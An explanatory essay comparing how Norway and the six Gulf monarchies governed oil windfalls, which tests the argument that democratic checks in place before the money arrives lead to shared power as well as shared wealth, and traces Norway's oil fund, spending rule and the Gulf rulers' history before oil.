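# Democratic Institutions Before or After a Resource Windfall: Norway and the Gulf States

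## What is being compared, and what does the argument claim?

Oil and gas made Norway rich, along with the six Gulf monarchies: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. Norway was already an old democracy when drillers struck oil under the North Sea in 1969. In the Gulf, the money reached ruling families before any lasting parliament or court could constrain them. This order of events is a common explanation for why their politics differ today. Some writers now apply the same reasoning to the wealth that might come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all tasks.

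Norwegians and Qataris both live better because of petroleum, but only Norwegians can vote out the people who manage it. Qatar's hereditary emir holds all executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the courts, according to Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026), part of the American organisation's yearly survey of political rights and civil liberties. Qatari citizens do share in the petroleum money, and are among the wealthiest people in the world.

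### Rents, rentier states and the resource curse

In economics, rent is income far above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. A windfall is a large, sudden rise in rents, like the one that followed the oil price increases of the 1970s.

A rentier state gets most of its income from foreign rents rather than from taxing its own people. The economist Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, adds that only a small part of the population produces the rent and that the government is its main recipient. The foreign origin matters because rent paid within a country requires a working domestic economy, while foreign buyers can support a state whose own citizens produce very little. According to Beblawi, oil provided more than 90% of budget revenue and at least 95% of exports in the Arab oil states of the time,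 but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the labour force.

Like the Gulf states, Norway sells its oil abroad, and its government takes a large part of the proceeds. But most Norwegians work in other industries and pay tax on their earnings. The Gulf states' being rentier states cannot be the whole explanation, because we also need to explain why Norway did not become one after its own windfall.

The term "political resource curse" covers two claims: that oil wealth makes democracy less likely, and that it keeps autocracies in power longer. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the political scientists Smith and Waldner find a third claim under the same label, that oil stabilises politics in general. If so, oil might protect a Norwegian democracy as well as a Saudi monarchy. For the Gulf, the claim about autocratic survival is the plausible one, because the ruling families were in power before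 the oil, though it may have kept them there. Smith and Waldner point out that the early studies of Middle Eastern rentier states did not claim that oil had put these families in power.

The Gulf ruling families did not face checks, meaning institutions that can refuse, expose or remove a ruler. Examples include elections, a parliament that controls the budget, independent courts, auditors and a free press.

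### Sharing wealth and sharing power

Citizens share the wealth when they receive money, jobs or services that the windfall pays for. They share the power when they can decide what happens to the windfall and remove those who manage it. Either can exist without the other, so there are four possible combinations. The scores in the table are out of 100 and come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. They cover political rights and civil liberties, but not income.

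| | Citizens share power | Citizens do not share power |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens share wealth** | Norway (99) | Gulf monarchies (from 9 for Saudi Arabia to 30 for Kuwait) |
| **Citizens have little wealth to share, or get little of it** | Malawi (68) | Equatorial Guinea (5) |

Malawi is included to show that citizens can have political power without wealth. In September 2025, President Lazarus Chakwera lost an election to Peter Mutharika, with 33% of the vote to Mutharika's 56.8%, according to the World Bank's *Malawi*. Chakwera accepted defeat, and Freedom House's *Malawi* (2026) raised the country's status from Partly Free to Free. About 76% of Malawians live on less than $3 a day. Malawi has had no oil windfall, so it provides no evidence about the effects of oil.

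"Wealth only" overstates how widely the Gulf monarchies share their wealth, because they share it only with citizens. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, explains how this works in the three richest, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. The state has enough oil money to hire most citizens who finish secondary school or college, at wages that buy a first-world standard of living. Private firms want cheaper labour and bring it in from abroad. Governments rarely give these workers citizenship, since each new citizen would take a share of a limited sum. As a result, 88% of the UAE's population are not citizens.

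The security of citizenship also depends on the ruler. By late 2025 Kuwait's government had stripped more than 50,000 people of their citizenship, saying they had obtained it by fraud or otherwise illegally, and Freedom House's *Kuwait* reports that many became stateless. The emir had dissolved the parliament in May 2024, so there was no elected body to object.

Other autocrats with oil do not share even the wealth. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, set Oman beside Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both then spent decades under a single autocrat. Both had natural resource rents slightly above $8,000 per head in the period from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, a drop of 94%. In Equatorial Guinea the corresponding figures are 263 and 109, a drop of 59%, which left the country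 worse off than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. (Eibl and Hertog call the Omani figure child mortality and the Equatorial Guinean one infant mortality. If the second really counts only deaths in the first year of life, the true gap in 2010 was wider still.)

Eibl and Hertog argue, roughly, that Oman's sultan was generous out of fear. When an organised movement wants to take over the central government, an oil-rich ruler has a reason to buy off the population and the money to do it. Oman faced such a threat in the 1960s and 1970s. In their worldwide test, oil-rich countries under threats of this kind had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher, over the following 15 years, than those without them. The evidence on primary schooling was mixed. Eibl and Hertog also expect welfare systems to last once established, because cutting them gives an opposition something to rally around.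 A Gulf citizen's benefits may therefore be fairly secure in practice, but they still depend on what the ruler thinks is necessary to stay in power, and a ruler who feels safe may see little need for them.

### The order argument, weak and strong

The order argument holds that checks on rulers in place before a windfall lead to shared power, while a windfall that comes first leads at best to shared wealth. It does not always lead even to that, as the cases of Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. People who make the argument often shift between a modest claim and a very ambitious one, and evidence for the modest claim does little to support the ambitious one.

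The weak form of the argument is that established democracies survive windfalls. To test it, one would list every country that had working checks on power when a windfall arrived, including any that later lost them, and count how many stayed democratic. One would then compare their survival rate with that of similar democracies that never found oil. Rich, old democracies seldom collapse anyway, so the survival of Norway's democracy is informative only if oil posed some danger to it.

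In its strong form, the argument is that the order itself decides the outcome. If Norway had found oil before it had a parliament, Norwegians would have ended up with the wealth but not the power. If oil had come late enough to Kuwait or Qatar, checks would have developed there first and lasted. This is a claim about histories that never happened, so evidence for it is much harder to find. The best evidence would be countries that were alike in income, education, neighbours and earlier government, differed in whether the windfall or the checks came first, and then developed differently. There would also have to be some reason to think that the Gulf monarchies were moving towards lasting checks when the oil arrived. If a good number of countries built solid checks after their windfall, the strong form would fail as a general rule, even if Norway fits it.

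The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. If whatever made Norway democratic by 1969 also made it careful with money, early checks would only indicate that a country handles oil well, and changing the date of the discovery would make little difference. The Gulf cases raise a similar worry. Smith and Waldner argue that the political resource curse, so far as it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to the major oil-producing monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. If they are right, much of the support for the "windfall first" half of the argument comes from neighbouring countries that have much in common besides the timing of their oil.

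### Conditional effects and the Polity score

In the statistical literature the order argument usually appears as a conditional effect, which means that what oil does to a country depends on something else about that country. Herb's example is Norway itself. It exports a great deal of oil and seems to suffer no curse, and the usual explanation is that the curse does not operate where political institutions were well developed before the oil. To put this into a statistical model, researchers multiply the two variables together. Let *weakness* run from 0 for the strongest institutions before oil to 1 for the weakest:

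democracy = a + b × rents + c × weakness + d × (rents × weakness)

One more unit of rents then changes democracy by b + d × weakness. This is b for a country like Norway, where weakness is 0, and b + d for a country at the other extreme, where weakness is 1. The conditional claim is that b is close to zero and d is negative, so oil damages democracy in the second country but not in the first.

A result like that would fit the order argument but would not establish its strong form. The measure of institutions has to date from before the windfall. A later measure would include changes caused by oil money, so the model could not isolate how institutions affected the use of that money. Even with an early measure, countries with different institutions also differ in many other ways, and the interaction term cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of institutions.

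Herb doubts that one condition is enough. Kuwait and the UAE are alike in most respects, yet Kuwait developed much more political participation and the UAE a more diversified economy. Herb traces the difference to Kuwait's elected assembly. Each further condition adds a term to the model, and the number of oil exporters is limited, so Herb concludes that careful case studies will teach more than large regressions. That seems right for a claim about the order of events, which depends heavily on who had which powers in which year, though a handful of cases cannot show how often a pattern holds.

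Most of these studies measure democracy with the Polity score. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* scores countries with at least 500,000 people from −10 to +10, for the years 1800 to 2018. Countries scoring from −10 to −6 count as autocracies, those from +6 to +10 as democracies, and those in between as mixed systems. An entrenched autocracy is one near the bottom of the scale, with almost no room for a challenger. Norway scores +10 and Saudi Arabia −10.

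Coders give each country up to ten points for democracy and up to ten for autocracy, then subtract the second total from the first. *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers 2013), the manual for an earlier version of the data, lists the weights. Limits on the chief executive carry the most weight. A country earns four democracy points if another body, such as a legislature, is at least the executive's equal, and three autocracy points if the executive's authority is unlimited. Seven of the twenty points between the top and bottom of the scale therefore depend on something very close to checks. The rest depend on how the country chooses its executive and how open political competition is.

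The score contains no data on civil liberties. It also does not measure who gets the money, so Oman's hospitals do not raise its score. Marshall and colleagues concede that the scheme scored democracies leniently and tended to cluster them at the top, so a democracy could lose some of its control over oil money and stay at +10.

### The timeline

The argument about order requires that Norway had democratic institutions before its oil windfall and that the Gulf states did not, and the dates mostly fit. The revenue dates below are approximate because no single year marks when oil money becomes a large part of a budget.

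| Country | Oil found | Large revenues from | First lasting elected parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1969 | around 1980 | 1814 |
| Bahrain | 1932 | mid-1930s | None before 2002; an assembly elected in 1973 lasted until 1975, and the elected chamber of 2002 shares its powers with an appointed one |
| Saudi Arabia | 1938 | around 1950 | None |
| Kuwait | 1938 | early 1950s | 1963, with suspensions from 1976, 1986 and 2024 |
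| Qatar | 1939–40 | 1950s | None |
| UAE (Abu Dhabi) | 1958 | mid-1960s | None |
| Oman | early 1960s | late 1960s | None with control of the budget |

Norway's parliament was about a century and a half old when the oil turned up. Nothing in the Gulf columns comes near that.

Kuwait is hard to place in this comparison. It adopted a constitution in 1962 and elected its first National Assembly in 1963, according to Gulf House, roughly a decade after its oil income became large. Bambridge (2024), in *Kuwait's prospects take positive turn*, judges that no other Gulf monarchy has tried anything like it. The assembly often challenged the government and had real influence for a body created after the windfall.

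On 10 May 2024 the emir dissolved Kuwait's assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) describes the decree as concentrating legislative and executive power in the emir and the government. In September 2026 Kuwait's Court of Cassation sentenced many former members of the assembly to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Kuwait was at least a partial exception to the strong form of the argument in 2023, but in 2026 it looks much more like a supporting case.

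## What checks did Norway have before oil, and how did they govern the money?

A parliament checks rulers only if it can refuse them money and remove them from office. Norway's parliament, the Storting, has been able to refuse money since 1814 and remove ministers since 1884. Both powers were routine by the time Norway discovered oil in 1969.

The constitution of 1814 gave Norway's parliament, the Storting, the right to set taxes, approve spending and choose auditors for the government's accounts. It also guaranteed freedom of the press. Most senior officials could be removed only by a court ruling, which made the civil service stable and professional. The king, whom Norway shared with Sweden until 1905, still chose the cabinet. After a long dispute over whether ministers should have to attend parliament's debates, the Storting impeached the cabinet and won. In 1884 King Oscar II asked Johan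 Sverdrup, the leader of the parliamentary majority, to form a government. Since then, except during the German occupation of 1940–45, no cabinet has been able to govern against a majority of the Storting.

Most Norwegians could not vote at first. The rules of 1814 gave the vote to officials, farmers with registered land and townsmen with property, which excluded more than half of adult men and all women. Men in general got the vote in 1898, women with some income or property in 1907, and the remaining women in 1913. Proportional representation followed in 1919. It matters for oil because it raises the share of votes a party needs to win, as Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) calculate in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*. Where each district elects a single member, a party can win with half the votes in half the districts, or a quarter of the electorate, while under proportional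 representation it needs about half. Anyone who wants to divide up a windfall therefore has to share it with many more people.

Norway also had strong organisations outside parliament. The trade union confederation dates from 1899 and the employers' association from 1900. Mehlum and colleagues consider each a check on the state and on the other, and add that union branches inside the oil companies monitor managers.

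These checks extended to how the government oversaw state companies. In November 1962 an explosion killed 21 men at Kings Bay, a state-owned coal mine on Svalbard. The opposition blamed the government's supervision of the company, and in August 1963 the Storting voted the Labour cabinet out. Labour was back within a month, but its ministers had learned that they could lose office over how a state company was run, and within ten years Norway had a much bigger one.

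Finally, Norwegians funded their state through taxes, which came to about a third of national income at the end of the 1960s. In June 1969, a few months before the oil discovery, the Storting passed a law introducing value-added tax.

### The waterfalls

Norway had already been through one rush for a natural resource. Around 1900, falling water became valuable because it could generate electricity for fertiliser and metal works. Under Norwegian law a waterfall belonged to whoever owned the riverbank, and many farmers were selling theirs cheaply, often to buyers with foreign backing. In 1906, a year after full independence, the Storting hurried through a law that required foreigners and companies to get a government licence, or concession, before buying a waterfall. Norwegians called it the "panic law". The Storting replaced it with permanent laws in 1909 and tightened them in 1917.

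A private company with a concession could build a dam and a power station and run them for a fixed period, 60 to 80 years under the 1909 rules and at most 60 under those of 1917. Public owners had no time limit. The company also had to meet conditions, such as buying Norwegian goods and selling some of its power to the local municipality. When the concession ended, the waterfall and the plant passed to the state without compensation, a rule known as *hjemfall*, usually translated as reversion.

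These laws restricted whom landowners could sell to and required foreign investors to get the cabinet's consent before buying. The cabinet could not set the terms freely, because parliament had written the main ones into law. The courts could have blocked the whole scheme. Opponents argued that reversion was confiscation and therefore unconstitutional, and a divided Supreme Court did not rule for the state until 1918. A court forced Norway to change the scheme in 2007, when the EFTA Court, which applies European single-market rules to Norway, held that reversion treated private owners unfairly. Norway responded by keeping its large waterfalls in mainly public ownership.

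Oil policy adopted most of this model. A company gets a licence for a limited time, risks its own capital and accepts conditions, while the resource stays publicly owned. Oil was easier in one way because no farmers owned the seabed.

In *Oil Management*, the economist Gylfason (2010) contrasts Norway's oil with its fisheries. He thinks the country has managed the fisheries poorly, with subsidies and limits on the size of trawlers, probably to keep people employed in the far north. The same parliament and civil service were responsible for both. Gylfason suggests that it may be easier to build a system from scratch, before anyone has an interest in the old one. If so, sound institutions were not enough by themselves, and it also helped that Norway set the rules for oil before it had an oil industry.

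### Rules for oil that nobody had found

Those rules date from a time when few people expected any oil. In 1958 Norway's geological survey told the foreign ministry that it could disregard the chance of finding oil on the continental shelf along the Norwegian coast. A huge gas discovery in the Netherlands the following year changed minds. In October 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum offered the government $160,000 a month for exclusive rights to explore Norway's part of the North Sea.

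The government turned Phillips down. In May 1963 it claimed the seabed's resources by royal decree, and in June the Storting passed a short act that vested them in the state and let the cabinet license companies to explore for them. Gylfason sees this as the foundation of everything that followed, because it gave the Norwegian people a legal right to the rents before there were any.

Others could have blocked or undermined the claim. Labour held 74 of the Storting's 150 seats, so the act needed votes from other parties. Britain and Denmark could have disputed the boundary, but in 1965 both agreed to a line midway between the coasts. The oil companies could have stayed away, and Norway took this threat most seriously. The first licences, in 1965, were generous to the companies. After Phillips found the large Ekofisk field in 1969, the state was able to ask for more. It did so after the price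 rises of 1973–74, and in 1975 the Storting added a special tax on oil profits to the ordinary company tax. Gylfason estimates that the state has collected about 80% of the oil rent over the years.

In June 1971 the Storting's industry committee set out ten principles for oil policy, which Norwegians call the ten oil commandments. (Mehlum and colleagues date them to 1970.) The state was to control all activity on the continental shelf and take part at every level. Norway was to become independent of imported crude, build new industries around oil and, as a rule, bring the petroleum ashore in Norway. A state oil company was to look after the country's commercial interests. Other principles covered nature conservation, the burning of waste gas, the far north and foreign policy. None of the ten concerned saving oil revenue, and Norway's reputation for thrift dates from a later period.

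Norway's parliament voted unanimously in June 1972 to found Statoil, the state oil company. At the same time it set up a separate regulator, the Petroleum Directorate, so that Statoil would not supervise itself. The ministry of industry made policy and, as shareholder, could replace Statoil's board. Statoil had to send its plans to the ministry every year, and the ministry put them before parliament. Major field developments also needed parliament's consent. Foreign companies needed a licence from the cabinet to drill, and they usually shared it with Norwegian partners.

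Norway forced foreign companies to take Norwegian partners, which Mehlum and colleagues call a risky regulation that could have ended in permanent favouritism and low productivity. They report that it instead produced an industry at the international technological frontier in about ten years. They credit institutions able to carry out the ten commandments more than the commandments themselves.

### Spending the money before it arrived

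The checks worked much less well on the budget. When the oil price quadrupled in 1973–74, Norway produced hardly any oil, but its prospects were excellent and foreign lenders were happy to advance the money. A 1974 government report to the Storting recommended extracting oil slowly, but the government borrowed to carry the country through the international recession and added tax cuts and subsidies to wage settlements. In 1977 the current account deficit exceeded 10% of GDP. The next year the government froze wages and prices.

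Mehlum and colleagues attribute part of that deficit to building the oil industry, a sensible expense that Norway paid for with foreign credit and later repaid many times over. But the public spending was a mistake, and Gylfason writes that Norway learned "the hard way in the 1970s" to use only a small part of the oil money for current needs.

Elected politicians approved the spending without bypassing the checks, and voters liked it. This complicates the order argument because it suggests that early checks are better at stopping a ruler from keeping a windfall than at stopping a country from spending it too fast.

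Norway also had some Dutch disease, in which resource exports push up wages and the currency until other exporters can no longer compete. Manufacturing fell from 20% of GDP in the early 1970s to 12–13% in the early 1990s, according to Mehlum and colleagues, who attribute part of the fall to competition from Asia. Gylfason finds weak symptoms. Exports hardly grew as a share of GDP after oil arrived, which suggests that oil displaced other exports almost one for one, and Norway has no company comparable to Nokia or Ericsson.

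### Taking the money away from Statoil

From 1973 the state usually gave Statoil at least half of every new licence, and foreign partners paid Statoil's share of the exploration costs. By the early 1980s the big fields were coming into production, and Statoil would clearly soon handle sums large enough to matter to the national budget. Conservative politicians feared that it would become a state within the state. They also suspected that it was close to Labour, because its first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, had been a junior minister in a Labour government.

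Kåre Willoch, the Conservative prime minister from 1981, set out to reduce the company's power. By 1983 he led a majority coalition that could have forced the change through, but in 1984 it made a deal with Labour instead. The likely reason is one that Mehlum and colleagues give for Norwegian oil policy in general. A party that expects to be in opposition soon has good reason to win its rivals' agreement, so that they don't undo its reforms. Norway changed cabinets 15 times between 1970 and 2011, and 13 of those changes moved power between the social democrats and the centre-right.

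The reform took effect on 1 January 1985 and split most of Statoil's licence shares between the company and the state. If Statoil held 50% of a field, for example, it might keep 20% while the state took over the other 30% directly. Before the split, all the income from the 50% went to Statoil, and the treasury received only taxes and dividends from it. Afterwards, the state paid 30% of the field's costs, and 30% of the income went straight into the national budget. Statoil managed the state's shares until 2001, when the government sold part of the company to private investors and gave the job to a new state company, Petoro.

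These direct holdings are still large. Petoro expects them to yield about a million barrels of oil and gas a day in 2026, and *Statens oljeformue verdsatt til 1409 milliarder kroner* (Mjelde, 2026) reports that they are worth 1,409 billion kroner.

Statoil could lobby against the reform but could not veto it, and its managers remained accountable afterwards. When the expansion of its Mongstad refinery ran about 6 billion kroner over budget, the government replaced the board in 1987 and Johnsen resigned.

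This episode is probably the best evidence that Norway's checks worked, because elected politicians reduced a new centre of power that oil money had created. A king or a dictator may also weaken an oil company that has grown too strong, but Norway's case differs because the cash went into a published budget that parliament votes on every year.

### The oil fund

In 1983, a government commission under the central banker Hermod Skånland proposed that Norway put its oil income into a fund and spend only part of it. Nothing came of the proposal until 1986, when the oil price fell by more than half within months. Willoch, who by then had no majority, tried to raise the petrol tax to help make up the lost revenue and made the vote a matter of confidence. The Storting voted no, and the government fell. The vote clearly showed parliament's power over an oil economy, though the majority used that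 power to refuse a tax the country arguably needed.

The Storting passed the law on the Petroleum Fund in June 1990. The fund receives the state's net petroleum income and the returns on its investments. Money can leave it only as a transfer to the state budget that the Storting has approved, so ministers cannot draw on it for favoured projects and state companies cannot borrow from it. The fund invests only abroad, which keeps the money from overheating the Norwegian economy and prevents politicians from steering it to firms in their districts.

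The fund was empty for its first years because Norway was in recession and the deficit in the rest of the budget used up all the petroleum income. The first deposit, of about 2 billion kroner, came in May 1996, 27 years after the discovery of oil. Given that delay, the fund can hardly be called an automatic result of Norway's old institutions, and the country learned partly from two decades of mistakes.

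By 2001 the fund was growing fast, and the parties needed to agree on how much of it to spend. Jens Stoltenberg's Labour government proposed that spending from the fund should, over time, follow its expected return after inflation, which the government estimated at 4% a year. A majority of the Storting accepted this guideline. If the estimate is right, spending only the return preserves the capital indefinitely. In 2017 Erna Solberg's Conservative-led government concluded that 4% was too optimistic and lowered the figure to 3%, starting with the 2018 budget.

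### One year's money

The table follows the money through the budget for 2026, using the estimates in the Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*.

| Step | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Taxes on petroleum companies | 302.5 |
| Other petroleum revenue, mainly from the state's own stakes | 254.9 |
| The state's spending on petroleum activities | −36.1 |
| Net petroleum income, all of it paid into the fund | 521.3 |
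| Transfer from the fund, to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget | −452.2 |
| Net addition to the fund | 69.1 |

The gross flows matter politically because ministers must first show the budget deficit without oil revenue, which was 452.2 billion kroner in 2026, and then ask parliament to cover it. The amount counted under the spending rule was higher, at 579.4 billion, because the finance ministry removes the effects of the business cycle and one-off items. The largest adjustment in 2026 was 94.2 billion kroner, mostly from a change in the timing of tax payments.

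Petroleum supplied 24.6% of the state's revenue in these estimates. Taxes on the mainland economy, meaning everything except oil and gas, supplied 68.7%, and other income supplied the remaining 6.7%. In 2024, when energy prices were higher, petroleum's share was 32.3%. Both shares are far below the 90% that Beblawi reported for the Arab oil states of the 1980s, and Norwegian governments still have to raise most of their revenue from their citizens.

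The spending limit for 2027 is easy to work out roughly. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster. Then:

3% × 22,014 billion = 660 billion kroner

At the old rate of 4% it would have been 881 billion, so the decision of 2017 now takes about 220 billion kroner a year off the table. (The official calculation uses the value at the start of the budget year, which nobody knew in September.)

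The government stayed below the limit, asking for 608.4 billion kroner, which it put at 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). It chose 2.7% because the finance ministry expects spending to overshoot in bad years, so that 2.7% in normal times will average out at about 3%.

Stoltenberg, now finance minister, submitted the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to Stortinget's *Statsbudsjettet 2027* (2026). Labour governs without a majority, so it had to bargain. On 25 November, Labour, the Centre Party, the Socialist Left and the Reds presented a deal that added 7.4 billion kroner of fund money, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports. That brings the total to 615.8 billion, or 2.8% of the fund's September value. The deal also gives hospitals another billion, sets the price of a monthly public transport pass at 499 kroner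 in every county and promises children free orthodontic treatment from 2028. The parties halved a planned cut in the social insurance contribution, so Norwegians will pay almost 2.5 billion kroner more in income tax than the government had proposed.

Norwegian politicians also cut the price of diesel by one krone a litre. Mehlum and colleagues had cited expensive petrol, along with good public health care, as a sign that Norway spends its rents differently from less democratic oil exporters, whose politicians buy support with cheap fuel. The cut is too small to overturn that conclusion, but Norwegian politicians are evidently tempted to do the same.

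In practice, sharing power means this kind of bargaining. Vigsnæs and Tjoflot (2026), in *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart*, invite Norwegians to look up their personal share of the fund, nearly 4 million kroner each. Nobody can withdraw that share, so a Norwegian's claim on the money is a vote and whatever the parties then agree to do with the fund.

### Who can stop the spending, and who watches the fund

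The spending rule is not a law. A majority of the Storting could ignore it in any budget, and no court would intervene. Spending ran above 4% for several years after 2001, when share prices fell, and above 3% during the pandemic in 2020. The rule allows this because governments are meant to spread large adjustments over several years and take account of the state of the economy.

It holds because nearly all the large parties have agreed to it and would attack a rival that broke it. But Gylfason wrote in 2010 that while the traditional main parties had wanted from the start to shield the economy from oil money, the Progress Party, founded in 1973, had not.

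The rule is hard to export for the same reason. Steinar Holden, an economist at the University of Oslo, warned about copying the Norwegian approach elsewhere in a 2013 article, *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway*. Any government can adopt a 3% rule and open an account abroad, but it is harder to acquire an opposition that reads the accounts or officials who will tell a minister that the sums are wrong. In a country without them, a ruler could set up the same fund and empty it at will.

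The Storting, Norway's parliament, makes the law governing the fund, the finance ministry writes the investment rules, and the central bank, Norges Bank, invests the money. Gylfason sees the point of this arrangement as keeping politicians at a distance from the money. The ministry reports to the Storting on the fund every year, the auditor general reports to the Storting rather than the government, and the Storting elects the council that supervises the central bank.

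In 2020 that council objected when Norges Bank hired Nicolai Tangen, a hedge-fund manager, to run the oil fund while he still owned a large stake in the investment firm he had founded. The Storting's finance committee sided with the council, and Tangen agreed to give up the stake. The Storting can also overrule the government on where the fund invests. In 2015 it made the fund sell its shares in companies that depend heavily on coal, although the minority government had preferred a milder approach.

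### A rule that grows with the fund

A limit of 3% restrains politicians much less when the fund keeps growing. The Norwegian government's figures show spending from the fund rising 41%, from 410.3 billion kroner in 2024 to 579.4 billion in the proposed 2026 budget, partly because of aid to Ukraine. As a share of the fund, spending rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so each budget stayed within the limit. But the share of non-petroleum state spending paid for by the fund rose from 21.5% to 26.8%.

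The fund gained more than 4,700 billion kroner between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026, and about 80% of that came from investment returns. Norway's public services now depend on the world's stock markets as well as on petroleum. In 2025 the fund dropped from more than 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, before recovering over the summer. If the loss had lasted, the 3% limit would have fallen by about 60 billion kroner, roughly eight times what the four parties added to the 2027 budget in November.

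The OECD describes a debate in Norway about whether to add a rule that limits spending itself. Under such a rule, a good year on the stock market would no longer lead to a bigger budget.

Relying on the fund carries a political risk as well as a financial one. In 1969, one check on Norway's government was that it depended on taxes from its people. Money from the fund is slowly taking the place of some of those taxes, and it covers a little over a quarter of government spending. That does not make Norway a rentier state, but the country has moved in that direction without anyone breaking a rule.

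### The quarrel over ethics

The loudest recent dispute has been about which companies the fund invests in. An ethics council advises on which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank decides. In 2025 the fund was criticized for holding shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and later sold them. It also excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar because of the company's part in Israel's warfare. Stoltenberg then paused the council's work, and parliament accepted this (Dingsøyr, 2026, *Johansen har klare krav til nye regler for oljefondet*).

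In November 2025 the government appointed a committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to review the rules. Its report of 15 October 2026 proposed letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and sometimes letting financial considerations outweigh ethical ones. According to Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, the committee would leave the climate rules mostly unchanged. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that Norges Bank would take on more of the follow-up with companies. One of the committee's members teaches at NHH, a business school.

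Stoltenberg had asked for the review partly because of what he called a paradox: Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for its defence, but its fund may not own the companies that make them. A Green politician, Oda Indgaard, called the proposal "completely crazy", and the leader of Labour's own youth wing also attacked it, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Amnesty International instead fears weaker independent scrutiny of human rights and less transparency. It calls the changes the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years in the full title of *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*.

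Amnesty's complaint bears directly on checks on the government. The ethics council embarrassed the government in 2025, and within months the finance minister was able to suspend its work. A majority in parliament allowed this, so the decision was democratic, but it shows how quickly a Norwegian government can sideline a watchdog when the larger parties agree.

The proposals now go out for public comment, and then the government will put forward its own version. Labour could probably get the votes from the right, where the Progress Party welcomes giving the fund more freedom and the Conservatives call the report a good starting point. But that would mean overriding the Greens and the Socialist Left, and Labour needs both parties to pass its budgets, according to Norway's News in English.

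## Who held power in the Gulf states when the oil money arrived?

In the Gulf sheikhdoms, the merchants who paid taxes to the ruler were best placed to restrain him, but they had lost most of their power over him before the large oil revenues came in.

In Kuwait, settlers chose a leader from the al-Sabah family in the mid-eighteenth century, and by local tradition he had to consult them. He dealt with the Ottoman Empire and the desert tribes, while the merchants owned the ships, paid for the pearl-diving season and traded with India. According to Country Studies' *Ruling Family*, a history from the US Library of Congress, the family consulted the leading merchant houses when picking each new ruler. The merchants could also leave, and around 1910 several of the richest moved to Bahrain in protest at Sheikh Mubarak's taxes. He had to give way to get them back.

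None of this amounted to an institution. Mubarak took power in 1896 by killing his brothers, and *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* (Alebrahim, 2021) dates the end of rule by consultation to his reign. In 1921 a new ruler, Ahmad al-Jabir, accepted a consultative council, but he stayed away from its meetings, the members quarrelled, and the council failed.

Merchants mattered less in some of the other territories. Qatar had only a few rich trading families. In what became Saudi Arabia, Abdulaziz Al Saud, known abroad as Ibn Saud, conquered most of the peninsula between 1902 and the early 1930s with tribal fighters and clerics' support, and ruled it personally.

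Britain strengthened the coastal rulers by signing treaties with one sheikh in each territory, because it wanted peace along the route to India. Bahrain's ruler signed exclusive agreements in 1880 and 1892, those of the future UAE had done so by 1892, and Kuwait's followed in 1899. Each ruler let Britain handle his foreign relations in return for protection. According to *A British Balancing Act* (Cecil 2022), a history thesis based on British files, rulers from Kuwait to Oman also promised between 1913 and 1923 to grant oil concessions only to companies that London approved.

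A sheikh with a treaty needed his own people less. MERIP's *Oil, Gas and the Future of Arab Gulf Countries* (1997) gives this as one reason the ruling families have lasted: they came to depend on foreign states for military protection, where they had once depended on groups at home. (British protection and oil may even explain why some of the smaller states survived at all, a source of bias that Smith and Waldner see in the statistics.)

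Japanese cultured pearls and the Depression then ruined the pearl trade in the 1930s, and a Saudi trade embargo hurt Kuwait further. Many merchants could not repay the Indian banks that had financed their diving seasons. The merchants had paid for schools and clinics in better years, and now wanted Sheikh Ahmad to pay for them. He refused, saying that tradition did not make this the ruler's responsibility. He was able to refuse because he had found a new source of income.

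### Whose money was it?

In December 1934 Ahmad granted the Kuwait Oil Company, a British-American venture, the right to look for oil for 75 years. The company paid him 475,000 rupees (about £36,000) on signature and agreed to pay a smaller sum every year until it found oil, then a royalty of three rupees a ton. Fanack's *Mubarak Al-Sabah and the British Protectorate* notes that the merchants rightly expected this regular income to reduce their influence. Britain also paid for the use of airfields. Both sets of payments went to the ruler, who kept most of the money. The rest of the al-Sabah family shared about 10% of the state's revenue, which left many of them poor and some ready to join the opposition.

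The arrangement was similar in Saudi Arabia. In 1933, Standard Oil of California made an initial payment of 35,000 gold sovereigns, most of it a loan, under its concession. The kingdom hardly distinguished the king's money from the state's at the time.

Bahrain's finances were more orderly. Its British adviser, Charles Belgrave, had run a state budget since the 1920s, and the ruler took about a third of the oil income for himself. The government received 1,816,180 rupees (about £136,000) in royalties for the first half of 1938, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Administration Report of the Persian Gulf for the Year 1938* (1939), an official British document. Belgrave's budget limited what the ruler could spend on himself, but it gave ordinary Bahrainis no say over his share or the state's.

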